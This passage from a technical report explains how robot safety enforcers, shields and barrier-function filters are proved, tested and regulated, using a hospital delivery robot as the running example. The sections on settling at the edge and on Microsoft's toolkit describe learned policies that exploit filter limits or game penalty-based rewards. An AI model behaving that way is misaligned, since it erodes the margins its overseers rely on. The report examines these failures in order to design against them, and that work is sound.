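2. Software generates artificial states in which robots are about to collide, without driving any robot into them.
3. The filter computes a safe command for each of these states, and the policy learns to imitate it.

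The paper compares this method with CBF-RL, which trains with a filter and adds rewards based on the barrier function. In the hardest scene, three robots with momentum had to avoid four obstacles and each other using only local sensing. Without a filter, CBF-RL had collisions in 44 per cent of episodes and the new method had none. CBF-RL was designed for single robots, and with one robot it had collisions in at most 4 per cent of episodes. The new method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes with local sensing, but it had collisions in up to 8.3 per cent of episodes when the policy received the full scene as input.

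Even zero collisions in 1,800 deliveries is compatible with a true collision rate of about 0.17 per cent. At 200 deliveries a day, that could mean a collision about every three days.

Gadipudi and colleagues also limit how far a policy can overstep. For robots that can change velocity instantly, they prove that if the policy never uses up the spare room $h$ more than $\bar\nu$ faster than the filter would allow, then

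$$h\ge-\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}.$$

If $\bar\nu$ is 0.1 metres per second and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the robot can cross its safety line by at most 10 centimetres, however long it runs. The designer can draw the line 10 centimetres further out to compensate. But the policy has to stay within $\bar\nu$ in every state the robot reaches, including states that training didn't cover.

For a team of 20 robots, the joint filter took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between commands, and needed every robot's position. The policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot, so a team has a reason to remove the filter. A single delivery robot gains much less from removing its filter, so the hospital should keep it on. Training the policy to work without the filter is still useful in case the filter fails.

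### Settling at the edge

Even with the enforcer on, a policy may learn to operate at the limit of what is safe. Projection makes this more likely because it moves every unsafe action to the edge of the safe set, so the policy gets a disproportionate share of its experience there. In the drone tests, projection still altered about half of the actions of policies trained with SAC, with or without a penalty. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones altered only 5 per cent.

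Other results show that agents can learn to avoid corrections. When PPO chose from a fixed list of actions, a penalty cut the share of actions altered by projection from 46 to 2 per cent. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) argues that a policy trained and used with the same filter learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid needless overrides. In a test by *FAITH*'s developers, a policy trained without the filter earned less reward and was slightly less safe when the filter was on.

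A robot that drives exactly at the one-metre limit has no margin for errors, such as overestimating its distance from the visitor in the dark coat. A penalty for corrections doesn't prevent this, because the filter doesn't correct a robot that stays at the limit. The hospital could train the robot with a stricter filter, such as one that keeps it 1.3 metres from people, and then use the one-metre filter in operation. The robot would then normally keep some distance from the limit, but its deliveries would be slower.

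### Microsoft's training toolkit

Microsoft's *RL Training Governance*, a tutorial for its Agent Governance Toolkit, describes software that turns rule violations into training rewards. It is designed for agents that call software tools. A rule engine checks each action, such as a database command, and can block it, change it or let it through with a warning. The software then calculates

$$\text{reward}=\text{task reward}-\text{penalties}+\text{bonus}.$$

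By default, a violation subtracts 100, 50, 10 or 1 points depending on its severity, and a run without violations adds 5. The total can't go below −100 or above 100.

These defaults can have unintended effects. In the tutorial's example, the task reward lies between 0 and 1. An agent that breaks no rules gets 5 points if it fails its task and 6 if it succeeds perfectly, so it has little incentive to do the task well. A single critical violation brings the reward close to the minimum of −100, so further violations in the same run barely lower it.

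In an alternative mode, any violation halves the task reward. This encourages violations when the reward is negative. For example, a robot that loses a point for every second of delay could have a reward of −10, which a violation would raise to −5.

The sample training loop would also need changes before use on a robot. It credits the proposed action but pairs it with the state after the action instead of the one before. It also runs each action twice, once in the training environment and once in the component that records violations. Repeating an action is harmless when it reads a database, but it could drive a robot twice as far as intended.

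A Microsoft tutorial says an agent can reach "0% policy violations" before production, where "policy" means a rule, but it reports no experiment. Blocking can keep violations at zero from the first episode even if the agent keeps proposing forbidden actions, whereas an action that gets only a warning still takes effect. Penalties alone can't guarantee zero violations in operation, because the agent may meet situations that training didn't include. They also don't cover hazards for which nobody wrote a rule. Before relying on such training, the hospital should count the violations the robot proposes as well as those it commits, and test the robot in simulation with blocking switched off.

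## Proving that enforcement holds

Even a well-trained policy may propose a forbidden action, so the hospital needs to know that the enforcer will stop it. A corridor offers infinitely many combinations of position, speed and timing, too many to test. A proof can cover all of them, provided its assumptions are true. But "enforcement holds" combines five claims, and each can fail while the other four are true:

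| Claim | How it could fail on the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Every action passes the enforcer | A technician's joystick sends commands straight to the motors |
| The enforcer's logic implies the formal rule | The braking formula leaves out the distance covered between two checks |
| The running code matches that logic | A rounding error turns a refusal into an approval |
| The fallback is available in time | The computer is busy with camera images and sends the braking command late |
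| The world fits the model | A heavy load of saline lengthens the stopping distance |

### A single channel to the motors

Security engineers call the first claim complete mediation. Qin and colleagues prove it for their governance layer by contradiction. Suppose a request reaches the motors without passing both of the layer's checks. The only route to the motors runs through the layer, so the request must have gone through it. If the request failed the admission check, the layer blocked it. If it failed the rule check, the layer rejected it or referred it to a person. Either way, it could not have reached the motors, which contradicts the assumption.

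This proof depends almost entirely on the premise that only one route exists. The layer's decision logs can't confirm this premise, because they would not show a command that bypassed the layer.

Engineers therefore have to check the channel itself. The prototype is meant to run on ROS 2, widely used robot software in which programs exchange messages. By default, any program on the robot's network can usually send a wheel command. The hospital's engineers would have to list everything that can move the robot, such as the docking routine, the joystick and the remote-support connection, and route each through the enforcer or remove it. Alternatively, the motor controller could accept only commands digitally signed by the enforcer. The engineers would then mainly have to inspect the motor controller and protect the signing key, instead of examining every program on the network.

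### A small invariant proof

Even with complete mediation, the checks can be wrong, as the wrongly approved requests in Qin and colleagues' simulation showed. To prove that the enforcer's logic guarantees the rule, engineers look for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every step and implies the rule.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a train that must stop before a given point as an example. The same reasoning works for the delivery robot driving straight towards a seated patient. Let $d$ be the distance left before the one-metre line and $v$ the robot's speed. The robot either brakes at rate $B$ or accelerates at rate $A$, and it chooses again within $T$ seconds. The enforcer always permits braking, but permits acceleration only if

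$$d\ \ge\ vT+\frac{AT^2}{2}+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}.$$

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers if it accelerates until the next check, and the last is its stopping distance from the higher speed. The invariant is that the robot has room to stop, $d\ge v^2/(2B)$. The proof has five steps:

1. The robot starts with room to stop. This is an assumption.
2. The invariant implies the rule, because a stopping distance is never negative. So $d\ge0$, and the robot has not crossed the line.
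3. Braking preserves the invariant. After $t$ seconds the robot has covered $vt-Bt^2/2$, and its stopping distance is

$$\frac{(v-Bt)^2}{2B}=\frac{v^2}{2B}-\Big(vt-\frac{Bt^2}{2}\Big).$$

 The distance left and the distance needed have shrunk by the same amount.

4. Acceleration preserves the invariant. The enforcer's test ensures room to stop after $T$ seconds, and after a shorter time the robot is slower and has covered less ground.
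5. The enforcer always has an action to permit, because braking requires no test.

With $B=2$, $A=1$, a speed of 1 metre per second and 20 checks a second, the robot may accelerate only if it is at least about 33 centimetres from the line. An enforcer that tested only the current stopping distance, 25 centimetres, would let it accelerate with 26 centimetres left. The robot would then cross the line by about 7 centimetres, even if it braked at the next check.

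For a shield computed from a finite model, the safe set is the invariant. The shield is correct by construction because the algorithm that computes it has been proved correct. The software that runs the algorithm may still contain a bug, but a much simpler program can check that no state in the finished shield's safe set breaks the rule, that each state has a permitted action, and that every permitted action leads to a state in the set.

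### Theorem provers for software and motion

More complicated machines need longer proofs, in which people easily make mistakes. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. It uses differential dynamic logic, in which a program can contain differential equations as well as ordinary instructions. The claim about the robot then has the form

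$$\textit{Init}\rightarrow[(\textit{Ctrl};\textit{Plant})^*]\,\textit{Safe}.$$

In words, if the starting conditions hold, the rule holds after any number of rounds in which the controller chooses a command and the robot then moves. The square brackets mean this is true for every choice and movement the model allows.

KeYmaera X's proofs are valid only if a core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code is correct. The software that searches for proofs is much larger, but a bug there can't make KeYmaera X accept a false proof. The main exception is arithmetic, for which it calls outside solvers. It can check some of their answers independently, but in practice only for problems of medium complexity. Engineers have used KeYmaera X to verify obstacle avoidance for ground robots, train control and ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

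These proofs don't need to cover how a policy makes its choices. Platzer estimates that writing out the decisions of ACAS X in full would have produced about half a trillion cases, so the verification treated them separately. Fulton and Platzer applied the same idea to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their agent can experiment with any action that the proved controller permits, so it stays safe during training as long as the model is right. In 2019 they extended this to several candidate models, such as one for a dry floor and one for a wet floor. The agent takes only actions that are safe in all the remaining models, and it discards any model whose prediction fails. The guarantee requires at least one candidate to be correct.

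### Checking a learned barrier function

Designers who can't find a barrier function by hand can train a neural network to act as one. Training adjusts the network at sampled states, so the network may still be wrong between them. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, prove two conditions for every state in the region they check. The function must be negative wherever the rule is broken. Wherever it is zero or positive, at least one command that the motors can carry out must satisfy the barrier condition.

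Their software works as follows:

1. It divides the possible states into small regions, which are triangles if the state has two quantities.
2. In each region it calculates simple upper and lower bounds on the network's output, the output's slope and the machine's motion.
3. If the least favourable values satisfy the conditions, the region passes. If even the most favourable values break a condition at some point, the function is invalid.
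4. If neither is the case, the software splits the region along its longest edge and tries again.

The software verified all six networks in the tests. dReal, a general-purpose solver, took more than 10 minutes on a network that the software verified in 1.7 seconds, and half an hour on one that the software verified in 5.8 seconds. dReal ran out of time on two others. The software's slowest verification took 36 minutes and examined about 3 million regions. Verification is harder for larger networks and for states with more quantities. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) covers using another neural-network verifier in control.

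Even a verified barrier function guarantees only that a suitable command exists, not that the filter finds it in time or that the robot stays safe between checks.

### From the proof to machine code

The invariant proof used exact real numbers, but a computer rounds them. In the example above, the robot needs at least 32.6875 centimetres to accelerate. If it has 32.68 and the software rounds this to 32.7, the enforcer approves a command that violates the condition in the proof.

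*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) closes this gap with a chain of proofs. The theorem prover KeYmaera X proves that the model is safe. The software then replaces exact numbers with intervals that are guaranteed to contain them, so the enforcer can refuse whenever rounding leaves the answer in doubt. A second theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL, checks this interval arithmetic, according to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*. Finally, CakeML, a compiler with its own proof of correctness, produces the machine code.

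The result is an enforcer that checks and corrects the commands of any controller, including a neural network. Bohrer and colleagues tested it on commodity robot hardware. The hospital would still have to trust the processor, the sensors and the wiring.

### A fallback in time

The invariant proof also assumed that the robot chooses again within $T$ seconds. In simulation, Qin and colleagues' two checks together took at most 0.72 microseconds in 99 per cent of cases. They expect each ROS 2 call on a real robot to add 100 to 500 microseconds, which is at most about 1 per cent of the 50 milliseconds between the delivery robot's commands.

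A proof, however, needs an upper bound on the slowest case, including when the processor is busy with other work. A time limit that holds in 99 per cent of cases is not enough, because at 20 commands a second, one command would miss it every five seconds on average. A separate timer should apply the brakes if no command arrives within the upper bound, and the brakes should work without the main computer.

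The value of $T$ also has to include the age of the measurements. If camera images are 0.1 seconds old when the command takes effect, the distance required for acceleration rises from 33 to 49 centimetres.

### ModelPlex

No proof completed in advance can establish that the world fits the model. Platzer gives the example that renaming a verified model of a bouncing ball "car" makes no actual car safer. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) address this by deriving tests from the safety proof and running them while the machine operates. One test checks, before each command takes effect, whether the verified controller could have chosen it. Another checks, after each movement, whether the model allows it.

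The second test needs only the measured states before and after the movement. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains why this is enough. The proof covers every movement the model allows, so if the model allows this one, the guarantee extends to the new state.

For the delivery robot, suppose the model states that full braking slows it by at least $B$. If $v^+$ and $d^+$ are the speed and distance after $t$ seconds of braking, the test is

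$$v^+\le v-Bt\quad\text{and}\quad d-d^+\le vt-\frac{Bt^2}{2}.$$

With $B=2$, a robot moving at 2 metres per second should slow to 1.9 metres per second within 0.05 seconds. When loaded with saline, it brakes at only 1.25 metres per second squared, so after 0.05 seconds it is still moving at 1.9375 metres per second and fails the first check.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to sensors with measurement error. If each speed reading can be off by 1 centimetre per second, the test has to tolerate a discrepancy of 2 centimetres per second, and it still detects the saline. If the error can be 5, the test has to tolerate 10 and misses the saline at this check.

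The test can also miss a consistent error. If the vision system overestimates every distance to the visitor in the dark coat by 0.8 metres, $d$ and $d^+$ are both too large by that amount and their difference is still correct, so the robot passes every check as it approaches the visitor.

By the time the robot fails the test, it has already made the movement. The fallback can still recover if it acts at once, but the proof of this assumes the same model is correct, so the robot also needs its low-speed response to model errors.

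### Adaptive shielding through parametric proofs

A designer can avoid many such failures by assuming very weak brakes, but the robot will then be slow even when its brakes are good. Feng and colleagues developed shields that start with cautious assumptions and relax them as measurements come in, without requiring a new proof.

In one of their models, a command $u$ produces an actual acceleration of $\theta u+\varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown but constant. The shield has a lower bound $\underline\theta$ and an upper bound $\overline\varphi$, so it can count on braking of at least

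$$\underline\theta B-\overline\varphi.$$

The designer proves the invariant once, with the bounds as symbols instead of numbers, so the proof covers any values that measurements later justify. Suppose the delivery robot commands braking of 2 metres per second squared, and the only known bounds are $\theta\ge0.5$ and $\varphi\le0.1$. Its guaranteed braking is then 0.9 metres per second squared, so when travelling at 2 metres per second it has to allow 2.2 metres for stopping. If measurements raise the first bound to 0.9 and lower the second to 0.05, the guaranteed braking rises to 1.75 metres per second squared and the robot has to allow only 1.1 metres.

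The measurements are noisy, so a bound may be wrong. The designer therefore sets a safety budget, the total acceptable probability of failure, and each statistical estimate uses up part of it. Once the budget runs out, the shield stops making such estimates. A learned component can decide when to combine measurements and how much of the budget to use, but only without seeing the measurements' values. The shield also never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle. Without these restrictions, the agent could select the measurements that happened to make its brakes look strong.

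Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run obeys the rule with a probability of at least one minus the budget, if the world fits the model with its unknowns. They tested the method in four simulated case studies, one of them in two versions. The table shows averages over three training runs:

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield | Training crashes, no shield |
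|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train that repeatedly crosses a hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on unknown slopes, irregular track and accurate sensors | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on unknown slopes, regular track and noisy sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Agents with either shield never crashed, as the proof implies for simulations that fit the model. In the train and aircraft tasks, the adaptive shield recovered 54 to 95 per cent of the reward lost with the fixed shield. In the bridge task, the robot could not learn to cross the river with the fixed shield, because the shield never used what the robot's lamp revealed about the bridge's position.

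The shields took up less than 15 per cent of training time. Of the 32 statements the designers had to prove, KeYmaera X proved 27 automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. These proofs cover the shields' logic but not the prototype's Python code, which would need separate verification before it controlled a real robot.

The weak point for the hospital is the assumption that $\theta$ and $\varphi$ stay constant. If the robot measures its brakes while empty and a nurse then loads it with saline, its bounds may be wrong. The robot should therefore return to the cautious values whenever its load changes. If every delivery starts with a new risk budget of one in 10 million, as each training episode did in most of the experiments, the total risk over a year's 73,000 deliveries is at most 0.73 per cent.

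### Whether the rule says what people meant

All five claims can be true of a rule that the hospital didn't intend. Suppose the designer measures distance from the robot's centre, which is 30 centimetres behind its front. A valid proof that the robot stays a metre from patients then applies only to its centre, and its front can come within 70 centimetres of them.

A proof can also succeed because its assumptions are too strong. Platzer notes that an implication is true whenever its first part is false. If the designer assumes that nobody is ever in the corridor, KeYmaera X will accept a proof that the robot never drives up to anyone there. Engineers can catch some of these mistakes by also proving that, under the same assumptions, the robot can meet a patient in the corridor and still complete its delivery.

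Other mismatches come from the people who wrote the rule. "Never drive to within a metre of a person" prevents the robot from bringing a parcel to a patient who can't get out of bed. The nurses may have assumed that bedside deliveries were an exception, while the safety officer may have meant to forbid them. A formal proof can't establish which of them is right. The hospital can find such disagreements by showing staff specific situations that the formal rule allows or forbids, preferably before spending weeks proving that the robot obeys it.

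## Testing enforcement and its record in operation

Even when a rule correctly expresses what the hospital intended, a proof that the robot follows it holds only if the robot's brakes, sensors and surroundings match the proof's assumptions. Testing the assembled robot on the real hospital floor can reveal faults that nobody thought to include in the model. But tests cover only the situations that come up during testing, so the hospital needs to know how much it can rely on a test with no failures.

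### What a clean record rules out

If each delivery independently breaks the rule with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ deliveries all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 clean deliveries, the bound on the breach rate is about 0.3 per cent. At 200 deliveries a day, a rate just below that would mean a breach about every two days. Keeping the daily risk to 1 per cent requires a rate of 1 in 20,000, and confirming that rate takes 60,000 clean deliveries, or 300 days. If one breach occurs during the test, the bound becomes about $4.7/n$ and the test needs nearly 95,000 deliveries.

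The formula also assumes that the robot stays the same and that the test conditions match normal operation. If 5 per cent of deliveries take place during visiting hours, 1,000 deliveries include only about 50 in those hours, so the bound for visiting hours is about 6 per cent. Engineers must restart the count when the software changes unless they can show that the change doesn't affect the rule.

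A well-behaved policy also rarely tests the enforcer. Suppose it proposes a forbidden action on one delivery in 100. In 1,000 deliveries the enforcer has to act only ten times, and ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. Engineers therefore need to trigger the enforcer deliberately, for example by replacing the trained policy with one that drives straight at a padded dummy.

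### Searching for failures

Random tests rarely hit unusual combinations. Suppose the enforcer fails only when the load is heavy (one delivery in 20), the floor is wet (one in 50) and a visitor steps out of a lift within a particular half-second (one in 100). If these are independent, the failure occurs once in 100,000 deliveries. A search in simulation can find it much sooner:

1. The software simulates a delivery and records the smallest gap between the robot and the visitor.
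2. It changes the load, the floor or the visitor's timing slightly, and keeps changes that make the gap smaller.
3. When the moving robot comes within a metre, the software saves the scenario, and engineers repeat it on the real robot with a dummy.

Near misses guide the search toward failures, so it doesn't rely on chance to find them. The program that attacked RoboGuard likewise tried to find instructions that RoboGuard wouldn't block.

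A search doesn't measure how often failures happen, because it deliberately selects dangerous conditions. For the same reason, the $3/n$ bound doesn't apply when a search finds no failures. The hospital needs the search to find faults it can fix, and randomly chosen deliveries to estimate the failure rate that remains after the fixes.

### Injecting faults

Engineers can also break something deliberately and check the response. On the delivery robot, useful faults include:

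| Injected fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| The camera repeats its last image for half a second | The enforcer notices that the image is old and brakes |
| Every measured distance is 0.8 metres too long | A second sensor disagrees, and the robot slows to its low-speed mode |
| The main computer sends a command 0.2 seconds late | The separate timer applies the brakes |
| The enforcer crashes while the robot is in a fire doorway | The fallback controller moves the robot out |

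The effect of a fault depends on its size. If the image freezes for half a second, a robot approaching a visitor at 2 metres per second ends up a metre closer than the enforcer calculates. Engineers should lengthen each fault until the response fails, because the point of failure shows how much margin the robot has.

The agent and the enforcer also have to be tested together. Ray proved that logs recorded without blocking can't show what the agent does after a block. The two may also share a processor, so a retrained policy that needs more computing time can delay an unchanged enforcer. Retraining doesn't invalidate the proof of the enforcer's logic, but the hospital has to repeat the combined tests.

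### What to report

A count of breaches means little by itself, since a robot that never leaves its bay has none. The hospital should ask for five measures:

| Measure | What to count | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | Breaches per 1,000 deliveries, with the upper bound | Counting with the robot's own vision system, which misjudged the visitor in the dark coat |
| Wrongful interventions | Blocks that a replay in simulation shows to have been unnecessary | Reporting only the total number of blocks |
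| Task loss | Parcels not delivered because of the enforcer | Averaging over quiet and busy hours |
| Delay | Minutes added per delivery, and the enforcer's slowest response | Giving only the average response time |
| Use of the fallback | How often it took over, for how long and how each case ended | Treating a stuck robot as a success |

Trends in interventions can also be misread. If interventions fall by half in a month, the policy may have learned to stay farther from people, or a dirty camera may have stopped detecting them. The hospital can use independent measurements, such as recordings from ceiling cameras, to find out which happened.

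### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

The automatic system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot over Arizona enforces one rule, that the aircraft must not fly into the ground. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) uses this kind of system as a worked example in which the pilot is the untrusted controller. The system takes over when impact is imminent and returns control once the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain.

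The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots saved. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that 12 F-16s and three F-22s were saved. The totals probably differ because they cover different dates and aircraft.

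The individual saves are convincing. For example, Popular Science reports that the system engaged at about 2,600 feet after a pilot lost consciousness over Nevada in January 2020. Without it, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed.

A list of saves can't show how reliable the system is, however, because it leaves out needless recoveries and crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths in crashes where a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, but a dozen saves can't confirm that figure. DefenceTalk quotes an Air Force engineer who counted 34 such F-16 crashes and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 crashes a year. A fair comparison would need crash counts and flight hours since 2014, separately for aircraft with and without the system.

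The system's design also limits how far its record applies to other machines. It relies on GPS and a digital terrain map, which can locate mountains but not moving obstacles such as hospital visitors. It also starts its recovery "at the last instant", as AFRL puts it, which should keep wrongful interventions rare but leaves little room for error. In April 2026, Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) described the system as still being expanded and upgraded.

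### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, developers loaded it with AI agents that had previously flown only simulated dogfights, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), an announcement by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December.

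The agents operated under several safeguards. According to The Air Current, a system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within safe conditions. Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. Shield AI, which developed one of the agents, explains in *Autonomy for the World* that the test teams also had criteria for breaking off an exercise, such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. I-Connect007's reprint of the announcement notes that a safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong.

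Dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed. Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights, in which the two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. These flights show that an old, fixed set of limits can work alongside new learned agents from several developers, which is the main advantage claimed for Simplex designs.

The 21 flights are weak evidence about how often violations occur. Even if no flight had broken a limit, they would leave an upper bound of 13 per cent on the chance of a violation per flight. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the series, so the flights didn't all test the same system. The totals for flights and software changes don't show how often a safety trip or the pilot intervened. Shield AI describes near-zero safety violations as a top priority, not as a measured result. Without separate counts for each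 layer, nobody can tell from a clean flight whether the agent behaved well or something else stopped it in time.

### Learned control of data-centre cooling

Google began using AI to recommend cooling settings for its data centres in 2016, and Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that the AI would control the cooling directly. CFOtech quotes their description of the process:

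1. Every five minutes, cloud software collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
3. The software selects the actions that use the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints.
4. The data centre's local control system verifies the actions before carrying them out.

The last step puts an on-site enforcer between the learned controller and the machines. People can also take control back from the AI, according to ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*. Packt Hub reports eight safety mechanisms in total and average energy savings of about 30 per cent.

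The savings show that a learned controller can remain useful under strict constraints, but not how often the local system rejected an action, how often people took over, or whether a temperature ever left its permitted range. The five-minute cycle makes enforcement easier than on the delivery robot, which issues 6,000 wheel commands in the same time.

Phaidra, a company that sells AI control for such plants, says it keeps the AI's settings well inside the limits in the customer's contract for the first few months. The hospital could similarly keep the robot at least 1.5 metres from people at first. If the robot then came closer than 1.5 metres but stayed more than 1 metre away, the hospital would discover a weakness before the robot broke the real 1-metre rule. The hospital should decide in advance how much evidence it needs before relaxing the limit, since a few months without violations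 may include few difficult encounters.

### Robots and driverless cars

Recent trials on physical robots have been much smaller. RoboGuard blocked 35 attacks on a real robot in 2025, which gives an upper bound of about 8 per cent on its failure rate, and only for attacks like those in the test. Agarwal's filter failed in 3 of 16 real trials in 2026, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 4 to 46 per cent. Frequent events, such as the joint-limit breaches on Muraccioli and colleagues' humanoid, are easier to measure.

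Driverless cars cover far greater distances, but fatal crashes are also far rarer. On US roads, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death. Minor collisions and hard braking provide data sooner, but a fleet can have fewer of them without having fewer deaths. A fleet's crash rate also measures the driving software and its enforcer together, so to judge the enforcer, investigators need to know what the software proposed each time the enforcer stepped in.

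### ASTM's practice for aircraft

Standards can require developers to collect some of this evidence. ASTM, an international standards organisation, wrote its standard practice for unmanned aircraft with components, including machine learning, that conventional methods can't certify. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active.

The practice has four trusted parts around the untrusted controller. An input manager checks the data, a safety monitor detects dangerous behaviour, a recovery function provides a safe alternative, and a switch chooses which output reaches the aircraft. The designer must work out where this protection applies:

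$$D_{\text{protected}}=D_{\text{recovery}}\cap D_{\text{monitor}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{recovery}}$ contains the conditions in which at least one recovery function works, and $D_{\text{monitor}}$ contains those in which at least one monitor works. If the delivery robot's monitor needs good light and its brakes need a dry floor, the robot is protected only on floors that are well lit and dry. The designer must ensure that the system operates only in such conditions.

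ASTM also requires the designer to account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and to detect failures in the trusted parts themselves. It recommends, but does not require, keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate, preventing rapid switching between controllers, and not using run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the main controller. The practice leaves the limit on false alarms to each system's specification. A hospital could use the whole structure but would have to supply its own numbers.

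### The industrial-robot standard

The revised standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), replaced an edition from 2011. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, it clarifies the requirements for functional safety, which means that the control system's safety functions work when needed. The revision also adds cybersecurity requirements and divides robots into two classes with different functional-safety requirements. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the old edition is expected to be withdrawn in spring 2027, and every robot manufacturer has gaps to close.

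The standard doesn't cover the delivery robot, because it applies to industrial settings and excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. A robot maker's certificate under it would therefore not show that the robot is safe among hospital visitors. The standard also treats a robot as an incomplete machine, so even in a factory, someone has to assess the finished installation.

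### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms. EUROGIP is a French organisation that follows European work-safety law. In the text that the European Union (2026) published before its July amendment, machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy face three specific requirements:

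- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Safety software must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the records must be kept for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

The first requirement suits the forbidden waiting room better than the distance rule, because the space around a visitor moves with the visitor. The second requirement would produce a large archive, because one robot makes about 210 million decisions a year.

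Other requirements apply to machinery in general. Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard, and fault injection can test this. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This requirement matters for the adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues, in which the assumed braking strength increases as measurements come in. A manufacturer would have to show that such changes can't make the robot dangerous, and the parametric proof could be part of the evidence.

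Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, lists six high-risk categories that need an outside assessor. They include safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This might cover a vision system that keeps learning to detect people, but it doesn't cover a fixed braking formula, even one that supervises a learned policy. The wording is less clear about a network that engineers trained in advance and then froze.

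The legal position changed again in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the main high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those developed for the AI Act to show that they comply.

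Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls this a "two-year limbo" and argues that standards can't replace legal protections. EUROGIP says the Machinery Regulation's existing health and safety requirements still apply in full. Both are right. A robot sold in 2027 must stay within its movement space, but the additional AI requirements may not yet apply to its manufacturer. A hospital that buys a robot before those requirements apply can write what it needs into the contract, including access to the decision logs and breach counts from an independent sensor.
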